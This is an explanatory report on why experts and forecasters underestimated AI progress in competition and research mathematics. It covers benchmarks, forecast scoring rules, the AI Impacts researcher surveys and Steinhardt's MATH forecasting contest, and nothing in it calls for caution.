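# Why Experts Underestimated AI Progress in Mathematics and Formal Reasoning

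## What is a forecast of AI progress in mathematics, and how is it judged?

A forecast of AI progress in mathematics is a numerical prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do in the subject, and by when. AI researchers, mathematicians and professional forecasters have published many such predictions since 2021. AI systems failed nearly all school-competition problems then, but by 2025 some had reached gold-medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and most of the forecasts turned out too low or too late. Judging how far off they were requires some background on the mathematical tests and on how to score predictions that include probabilities.

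### The mathematics

Formal reasoning here covers competition problems with a single answer, written proofs, computer-checked proofs and open research problems. For a forecaster, they differ mainly in who or what decides whether the machine's work is correct.

Problems with a single correct answer are the easiest to mark. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 7,500 for training AI systems and 5,000 for testing them. Each solution ends in a boxed final answer, which a program compares with the correct one, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. The problems can be difficult for people. The researchers gave twenty of them to each of six university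 students, who had an hour and no calculator. The lowest score was 8 out of 20, from a student who disliked mathematics, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

FrontierMath marks answers in much the same way, but its problems are far harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, runs it with funding from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI also has exclusive access to some of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has held 338 problems since June 2026, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, and nearly all of them are unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower tiers as starting at undergraduate level and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The AI system submits a short computer function that returns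 its answer, and gets one point or none. One of the people who wrote Tier 4 problems explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that marking on this scale is possible because the answer to even the most abstract question must be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, which is too long to guess by luck.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that a system can reach right answers on both MATH and FrontierMath through memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut instead of sound reasoning. Requiring written proofs removes much of this problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students that began in 1959, sets six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Only a complete and correct proof earns full credit, as Art of Problem Solving's *International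 Mathematical Olympiad* explains. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, about half the contestants win medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silver to three bronze, so about one in twelve wins gold. Human graders have to read the proofs, so it matters who grades an AI system's attempt.

Lean removes the need for a human to grade proofs. It is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Such formal proofs must include steps that a human reader would take for granted. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in Metamath, an older language, where the proof of a small fact about odd numbers has to establish that 1 is a complex number. This precision lets a program grade any number of attempts, and developers can train a system on them by trial and error. But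 the program checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, so someone must make sure that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition statements in three formal languages, people translated the problems into these languages by hand, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022).

Open research problems have no answer key. The most famous are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each. A less famous list, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, contains problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

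### The forecasters

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in question, but a forecast about machine mathematics involves two fields, so "expert" has meant quite different people in this debate. A machine-learning researcher knows how engineers build AI systems and how quickly the systems have improved. A mathematician knows what makes a problem hard, at least for people. Either can be badly wrong for lack of the other's knowledge, so it matters which kind of expert made a forecast.

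The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. This one had 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On its questions about mathematical tests, "domain expert" therefore means a specialist in AI, not a mathematician. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two groups specialists and generalists. The Forecasting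 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the superforecasters had earned their name on short-range questions. It is less clear how well this skill extends to events a decade away.

Some forecasts come from crowds. On Metaculus, anyone may enter a probability and revise it later, and the site combines the entries into one community forecast. On prediction markets such as Manifold and Polymarket, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Epoch AI classifies all three sites as prediction markets, although Metaculus forecasters don't trade. A crowd may include machine-learning researchers, mathematicians, superforecasters and casual participants, and outsiders usually can't tell in what proportions.

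### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast is a probability by a date, such as "20% that an AI system does X before the end of 2027". How it is judged depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether X happened. Suppose X is "prove a Millennium Prize Problem". A computer may accept a formal proof years before the mathematical community has digested it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) distinguishes the two, explaining that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The same forecast could be right if X requires only a correct proof and wrong if it also requires broad acceptance. Benchmarks can also change after a forecast is made. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so any earlier forecast about that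 benchmark needs a rule about which version counts.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a median year. One forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle of its members' answers. If three people answer 2027, 2030 and 2060, the median is 2030 and the average is 2039. Organisers tend to prefer medians because one very late answer has little effect on them. But a median year doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks earlier dates are. Two forecasters may both give a median of 2040, while one puts the chance of the event by 2026 at 3% and the other at 25%. If it happens in 2026, both medians are fourteen years too late, but the second forecaster had allowed for it much more than the first.

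The fullest forecast of a benchmark score is a distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible scores. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of collecting one. In the first, organisers divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of each. In the second, they ask for the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of staying at or below, then do the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Among 1,147 participants answering questions on topics such as exchange rates, a person's accuracy in the first survey predicted their accuracy in the last much better when the percentages were fixed (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.26 with bins). Bins are the older method, and they seem to make it harder to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

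The crudest measure of a miss is the signed error, outcome minus forecast. A positive error means that the forecaster underestimated progress. When the forecast is a median year, the error has to be forecast minus outcome, so that a positive error still means an underestimate of progress.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 20% is neither right nor wrong when the event occurs, so probabilities are usually judged with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the two that matter most for forecasts of AI. Let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

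- The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared distance between forecast and outcome.
- The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened: −log p if the event occurred, −log(1 − p) if it did not.

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, though some writers flip the sign so that higher is better. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

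In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the probability that an AI system will pass a mathematical test by a given date. One says 5% and the other says 20%. The table shows each forecaster's penalty if the system passes and if it doesn't, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event does not happen |
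|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 1.61 | 0.0400 | 0.22 |

If the event happens, both forecasters score badly, and the one who gave it a 5% chance scores worse. If it doesn't happen, that forecaster scores better than the other, but by a much smaller margin.

The Brier score squares the distance between p and y so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose the penalty were the distance itself, and the second forecaster believed the probability was 20%. The average penalty for stating a probability p would then be 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p, or 0.2 + 0.6p, which is smallest at p = 0, so the forecaster would do best to call the event impossible. With the square, the average penalty is smallest at p = 0.2. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the smallest average penalty,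 and both rules in the table are strictly proper.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat improbable events differently. When an event happens, the difference between two forecasts' logarithmic penalties depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so 20% against 5% gives log 4, about 1.39, and so does 4% against 1%. The Brier gap shrinks from 0.26 in the first pair to 0.06 in the second. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) treats the same contrast in a field where nearly every event is improbable. When the true probability is one in a thousand, the average Brier penalty depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and that probability, so a forecast of zero is penalized no more on average than a forecast of two in a thousand. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says zero and sees the event happen gets an infinite penalty. Greenberg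 (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considers that a defect for teaching, since one awful forecast can outweigh hundreds of decent ones. Such a severe penalty is arguably desirable, however, for judging people who called an AI achievement nearly impossible.

A forecaster needs both calibration and sharpness to get a good average penalty, as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events a person calls 5% likely, about one in twenty should occur. On a plot of observed frequencies against stated probabilities, a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities move towards 0% or 100%. If AI systems pass a third of the tests in a tournament, a person who answers 33% to every question is perfectly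 calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which tests the systems will pass.

### What one surprise is worth

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single event cannot refute it. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 5% likely should happen about one time in twenty. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, there is a 64% chance that at least one occurs. One such event therefore does not show that the forecasts were badly calibrated. Epoch AI had a related worry about striking results in AI mathematics, so *About FrontierMath* (2026) presents its list of open problems partly as a "denominator", a fixed set against which to count the successes.

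A single event can change how much to trust one forecaster relative to another. The 20% forecaster gave the outcome four times the probability that the 5% forecaster did, so the evidence favours the 20% forecast by four to one. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the 20% forecaster by that ratio. Someone who trusted the 5% forecaster ten times as much, because of a long record, should still prefer that forecaster by ten to four. The ratio does not show that 20% was a good forecast, since a forecast of 80% would have beaten it by the same factor of four.

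Several surprises can be added together only if the events are independent. Greenberg explains this using the logarithmic score. The sum of a forecaster's penalties is the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities given to what happened, and multiplying those probabilities is legitimate when the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four benchmark thresholds a 5% chance of being reached. If the four are independent, the chance of all of them being reached is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, so that outcome would be strong evidence against the forecasts.

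But suppose the forecaster saw a 10% chance that somebody would find a much better way of training AI systems on mathematics. If that happened, each threshold would independently have a 50% chance of being crossed, and otherwise none would be. Each threshold still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of crossing all four is now 10% of one sixteenth, or one in 160. That is a thousand times higher than if the four were independent, so crossing all four counts far less against the forecaster. Mathematical benchmarks are much closer to this case than to independence, because one improvement in method tends to raise scores on all of them. Similarly, a hundred specialists who read the same papers and missed the same event did not fail independently.

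### When the outcome is a score

Organisers often report the probability that forecasters gave to the actual outcome. This is clear enough for a yes-or-no question, but for a benchmark score the probability depends on how the possible scores were divided into ranges.

The probability that a forecast gave to a test score depends on how wide the bins are. Suppose the best AI system scores 83%. Forecaster A had put 24% on the range from 80 to 100, spread evenly. Forecaster B had put only 12% there, but 9 of those 12 points were between 80 and 85. If the organisers treat 80 to 100 as one bin, A gave the outcome 24% and B gave it 12%, so A wins. If the bins are five points wide, A gave it 6% and B gave it 9%, so B wins, though neither forecast has changed. Bins one point wide would bring both figures below 2%, because each narrower bin holds less of the same forecast. A low percentage on a score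 question therefore can't be read as the same degree of surprise as a low percentage on a yes-or-no question.

Some scoring rules avoid this problem. The logarithmic score for a continuous quantity, as Waghmare and Ziegel define it, uses the forecast's density at the actual result, meaning the probability per benchmark point there. The continuous ranked probability score also needs no bins. It uses the probability the forecaster gave to the result being no higher than 50, no higher than 51, and so on for every possible threshold, applies the Brier penalty to each, and adds the penalties up continuously along the scale. If a forecaster names one figure with total certainty, the sum is the distance between that figure and the result, so the penalty is in benchmark points and a near miss receives a small one.

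The Forecasting Research Institute summarised its 2022 tournament by reporting the probability that each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. For the benchmark questions, it published these probabilities without the bins they were based on. Two groups that answered the same question faced the same bins, so comparing their percentages is fair for that question and those bins. Either percentage alone is a much less reliable measure of how wrong the group was.

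## What did AI researchers predict about machine mathematics between 1958 and 2023?

The earliest well-known forecast about machine mathematics was much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, published predictions that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, write music, and "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an internet mailing list, reproduces the wording.

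Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had already built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems were already known, but one of the program's proofs was neater than the book's. The three men tried to publish their results with the program as a co-author, but according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to print a paper that a machine had helped to write.

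By 1968, when Simon and Newell's ten years ended, no computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem. How late their prediction was depends on how strictly one reads it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, an open problem since 1852, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer checked in about 1,200 hours. The theorem was important, but the ideas in the proof came from people. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after searching for about eight days. The conjecture, from the 1930s, concerned whether three particular axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, and some very good logicians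 had failed to prove it. This result was much closer to what Simon and Newell described, although a person had posed the conjecture and the result mattered mainly to specialists.

The signed error is −8 years if the four-colour theorem counts and −28 if only the Robbins proof does. The error is much larger if "discover" means that the computer must also think of the theorem. *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the 1958 predictions were a bit of an embarrassment to the field for a while. That embarrassment may have made later researchers more careful about naming dates, though nobody has shown that it did.

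Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and dates that had already proved wrong looked much like those still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from old age. These dates are for human-level AI, not mathematics, so they bear on the subject only indirectly. But they raise the possibility that forecasters choose a comfortable number of years ahead rather than a particular date. If so, people who answer the same question several years apart should give roughly the same number of years each time.

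### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues sent nearly identical questions, including some about mathematics, to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The respondents were all experts in AI, but probably few were research mathematicians, and the organisers did not select anyone for skill at forecasting.

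| Survey | Who received it | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2023 figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Low response rates are normal for surveys of this kind, and the organisers checked for signs that respondents differed from non-respondents. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, so the sample underrepresented people from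 the companies building the strongest systems. Most such differences, though, had little effect on answers to general questions about human-level AI.

Each respondent saw only a few milestones, which keeps the survey short but makes some samples small. In 2016, 45 people answered the question about the Putnam competition and 31 answered the one about proving theorems. In 2023, each milestone received around 250 estimates.

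Two mathematical milestones appeared in all three surveys. The first was to perform as well as the best human entrants in the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The second was to routinely and autonomously prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", including coming up with the theorems. This is close to Simon and Newell's question. In 2023 the organisers added a third milestone. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, an AI system had to solve one without further human input. None of the surveys had an item about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

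Each respondent gave three probabilities with dates, such as a 10% chance within five years, a 50% chance within twenty and a 90% chance within sixty. The organisers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average curve reached 50%, rather than the middle answer. Half of the respondents chose years for fixed probabilities, and the other half chose probabilities for fixed years. This difference affected the answers, as a later section explains.

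In the 2016 survey, the estimate was 33.8 years for a top Putnam score and 43.4 years for publishable theorems, the two longest waits among the 32 milestones. Respondents expected 20 of the milestones within ten years, and a bestselling novel slightly before a top Putnam score. In 2023 the longest waits among 39 tasks were 22 years for proving publishable theorems and 27 for solving an unsolved problem. Respondents expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house sooner, in 17 years, and they put the Putnam milestone within ten.

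The 2023 answers also seem slightly inconsistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but their date for a machine solving a famous open problem was 2050. Different people answered the two questions, and hardly any human worker has solved such a problem, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they show how far beyond ordinary work AI researchers placed this kind of mathematics.

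### When AI reached the milestones

Contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition have six hours to write proofs for twelve problems, and the typical contestant scores only a few points out of 120. In 2024, George Tsoukalas and colleagues released PutnamBench, a collection of 640 past Putnam problems written so that a computer can check the proofs. Existing systems at the time could solve only a handful of them.

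In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, with proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The best human score on that paper was 90. This was an old paper, however, and the model used far more computation than a six-hour exam would suggest. On 6 December 2025 a start-up, Axiom Math, tried its system AxiomProver on the new paper. It solved eight of the twelve problems within the time limit and the other four afterwards, all with proofs that the Lean proof checker accepted. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, 10 fewer than the best human score in 2024. So by the end of 2025 AI had passed the best contestants when given unlimited time, and was close to them under exam conditions. The survey question has no time limit, so 2025 seems a fair date for the milestone.

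The milestone could arguably be dated earlier. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, do it in less than a year. By that definition, a success in December 2025 suggests that the milestone may already have been feasible at the start of that year or even in late 2024. The table below uses the date of the demonstration, so it may understate the forecasters' error by up to a year.

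The theorem milestone is harder to date. By 2026 AI systems were proving results good enough for top journals, but they were mostly settling questions that mathematicians had already asked. Whether they proved such results "routinely" is a matter of judgment, and the case is weakest for the requirement that they generate the theorems themselves. The earliest reasonable date is therefore 2026, and a strict judge could say that AI hasn't reached the milestone yet. Each year later that the milestone is dated would reduce the forecasters' error by a year.

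The obvious candidate for the third milestone is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which a later section discusses. If people steered the work, there is again some room to dispute whether it met the condition "without more input from humans".

The 2022 survey papers show dates for individual tasks only in charts, so the 2022 column below uses figures from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. Alexander used the median answer, while the survey's organisers used an averaged curve. The two methods can differ by years because extreme answers shift the averaged curve much more than they shift the median. For 2016, Alexander gives 2051 for the Putnam milestone and 2066 for theorems, while the organisers' method gives 2050 and 2059. The 2022 column is therefore best compared with his 2016 figures, not directly with the neighbouring columns.

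| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey (middle answer) | 2023 survey | Reached | Error in years: 2016, 2022, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2050 | 2027 | 2033 or sooner | 2025 | 25, 2, at most 8 |
| Routinely produce theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 at the earliest | At most 33, 11, 19 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 | 24 (2023 only) |

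All the errors are positive, which means that the respondents underestimated progress every time. In 2016 they were wrong by decades on both questions.

Yet the 2016 survey had a good reputation for some years. Alexander compared its forecasts with events up to 2023 and counted six milestones that came sooner than the experts expected and six that came later or were overdue. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, likewise judged the forecasts reasonably well calibrated, with progress slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language. Levermore (2023) similarly judged which milestones had become feasible by February 2023. None of these checks could reveal the survey's largest errors, which were in its two mathematics forecasts, because AI had reached neither milestone by then and the forecast dates were still decades away.

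### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers revised their forecasts for mathematics more than for almost anything else. By Alexander's figures, the Putnam date moved 24 years earlier and the theorem date 29 years earlier, while the typical milestone moved three years later. Later surveys show shifts in the same directions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 dates and found that 15 had moved later and only three earlier. Both mathematical milestones were among those three, as the dates in the table show.

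The mathematics forecasts don't fit what Alexander calls Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's observation that transformative AI always seems to be about thirty years away. The law describes the other milestones fairly well, since their predicted dates slipped by three years in six, about half the slip that a constant wait would produce. In mathematics, the predicted wait fell from 50 years to 15 for theorems and from 35 to 5 for the Putnam competition. The most likely reason is that language models able to solve some school-competition problems had appeared in the meantime, though the survey results can't confirm this.

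On this reading, the 2022 survey's median forecast for the Putnam competition deserves some credit, since 2027 was only two years too late. But the median was also 2027 for 15 of the survey's other 31 milestones, including folding laundry, assembling any Lego set and playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which Alexander's judges thought AI had managed in 2019. Respondents seem to have said five years when a task sounded difficult but not remote, so the Putnam forecast, though accurate, looks less like insight into mathematics.

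By October 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, AI researchers had brought forward their date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. They moved 21 of the 32 repeated milestones earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. To check which changes were more than noise, Grace and colleagues ran a statistical test on the half of the respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. The date for a bestselling novel had come forward by about six years, which was very unlikely to be chance. The Putnam date had come forward by about three years, but the margin of error ran from five years later to eleven years earlier. The theorem forecast had moved by less than a tenth of a year.

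The test is too weak to prove that opinion about theorems stood still, since its margin of error is about seven years in either direction. But it shows no sign of movement, at a time when the same group had become much more impressed with AI in general. (The apparent retreat in the table, from 2037 in the 2022 survey to 2045 in the 2023 survey, comes from the difference between the two methods.) Respondents had just watched machines write fluent essays, and they adjusted their views of novels and of human-level AI, but they don't seem to have taken this as much evidence about research mathematics.

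The organisers warned against relying on these numbers because their respondents were experts in AI research rather than forecasting, individual answers varied widely, and small changes in wording shifted the overall results. These concerns are fair, but they mostly explain why the dates would be noisy, and noise alone would have made some of the mathematical forecasts too early.

Respondents' forecasts for publishable theorems missed by fewer years in 2023 than in 2016, but by more relative to the time left. The error fell from at most 33 years to at most 19, though some of that drop was bound to happen because later forecasters are closer to the event. In 2016 respondents expected to wait 43 years and the wait was about ten, so their estimate was about four times too long. In 2023 they expected to wait 22 years and the wait was about three, so their estimate was about seven times too long.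 That year they also expected to wait 27 years for a famous open problem, about nine times the actual wait of about three years.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast for the theorem milestone moved from 2059 to 2045, or two years earlier for each year that passed. If they had kept revising at that rate, by about 2030 they would have been forecasting the milestone for that same year. If 2026 is the right date for the milestone, AI reached it about four years earlier than even that trend implied.

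## How did forecasters do on the MATH benchmark?

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on MATH, a benchmark of American school-competition problems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, paid forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The record then was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google announced that its language model Minerva had scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

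### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilistic forecasts. The prizes totalled $30,000, or $5,000 for each of six questions, spread over the four years. Two questions were about the computing power that countries and organisations use for AI. For each of the other four, entrants gave a probability distribution for scores on a benchmark: MATH; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level; Something Something v2, a video recognition test; and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system.

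| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. The other two results fell inside the intervals, but towards the edges. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should miss one time in ten, so two or more misses on four independent questions would happen only about 5% of the time. But language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU, so the questions weren't independent, and the two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% figure implies. The forecasters also overestimated progress on altered images, which counts against the idea that they were simply pessimistic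 about AI.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Minerva's result came out the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have been about six points too optimistic. Benchmark records move in jumps, so the error of a forecast for a single date can depend heavily on whether that date falls before or after a jump.

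But this kind of luck can't explain the later years. The table compares the August 2021 forecasts with what happened. The last two rows give limits, because the record at the end of 2024 was 94.8% and a record cannot fall.

| Date | August 2021 forecast | Best score | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 |
| June 2024 | 31% | Between 69.6% and 94.8% | Between 39 and 64 |
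| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least 43 |

The forecasters' range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%, so the result was at least 35 points above their upper end. Yet they had predicted that the score would grow by at least 45% every year, to over seven times its starting value, which seemed bold to Steinhardt in 2021.

### Were the forecasters careless?

A miss this large might be due more to a badly run contest than to surprising progress. Steinhardt took this possibility seriously and discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the result in a talk to a workshop on mathematical AI, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

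The prizes were small. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so an average question offered roughly $20 per person. The organisers kept more of the money for later years, offering $3,000 for all six questions in 2022 and $12,000 in 2025. If they split the $3,000 evenly, the prize for predicting MATH in June 2022 was $500, or about $8 per person. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which a later section discusses. Steinhardt later conceded that these forecasters did not seem very good at AI questions, or were not trying hard enough.

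Forecasters with better records and better pay did no better. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, was then first on the leaderboard of another forecasting site, INFER, and ninth on Metaculus. In 2021 Lifland published forecasts with a note that the crowd expected too much progress on MATH by 2025, since the dataset looked extremely challenging. Minerva's score of 50.3% was even more of an outlier under Lifland's forecast than under the crowd's. Lifland had not made the forecast as wide as Hypermind allowed, but thought afterwards that even with complete freedom to shape the distribution, the score would very probably still have been above its 95th percentile.

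Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) attributes the underestimate partly to neglected precedents. Interest in language models had surged after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and many easy improvements were still untried. Systems also tended to improve quickly on new language benchmarks, and had passed the human score on one of them, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed to an even closer parallel, the language test LAMBADA. The best score on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication, almost exactly as happened on MATH. Evans thought that a forecaster in 2021 should have given more than a 5% chance even to a score of 80%, though he admitted that this was hindsight.

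Despite the miss, Lifland finished 70th of the 146 people in the contest's 2022 ranking, slightly above average, because the rest of the field had missed too. Lifland also moved the median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

Steinhardt had meanwhile paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Its members earned a high hourly rate and used software that put no limits on the shape of their distributions, so they could not blame a poor forecast on low pay or restrictive software, as the Hypermind crowd could. They forecast what the record score on MATH would be in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance to a higher score even by 2026.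 Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so the two checks may not be fully independent, but they used different methods and incentives.

Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind forecasts were so high. He wrote at the time that a machine that solved more than half of the MATH problems would be impressive, and that 80% would be extremely impressive. He thought it was wild that the forecasters' trend would reach 80% in about 2028, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but both forecasts turned out to be too low, and his was further off.

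He argued from this that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, since he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, someone had even told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do. This is weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession. *Language models surprised us*, an essay on the same forecasts, reported finding no similar advance predictions by other machine-learning researchers.

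In July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that one of the company's models had reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad, and recalled a forecast he had made in 2021. At the time of the forecast, Wei was a doctoral student under Steinhardt, who asked him to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The actual record was at least 65 points higher. Wei was recalling the forecast four years later, in a post celebrating the field's progress, and people whose old forecasts were reasonable have less reason to mention them. Still, few people would invent a forecast that makes them look bad, and Wei's fits what Steinhardt suspected about his colleagues.

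These checks are strong evidence against carelessness as the main explanation, because the people who knew more or tried harder mostly expected lower scores. The poorly paid Hypermind crowd had a median of 52% for June 2025. Samotsvety's median for 2026 was below 50%, Lifland thought the crowd was too optimistic, and Wei predicted 30%. A more diligent or more expert group of entrants in 2021 would probably have made a larger error.

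### The second round

After the first results came in, Steinhardt registered his own forecast instead of relying on other people's. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which he published in July 2022, describes the method. His research group spent one hour listing considerations, looking up relevant facts, making first estimates, and then discussing and revising them. For MATH, they considered the overall trend, several possible sources of improvement and how much each might add. A later section of this report compares those sources with what actually raised the score.

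By 30 June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, from an OpenAI paper. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that this was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile. These are good results, but they show only that his forecasts were well centred, since even a very vague distribution can have the outcome near its middle. Steinhardt also warned that he had only two questions to go on.

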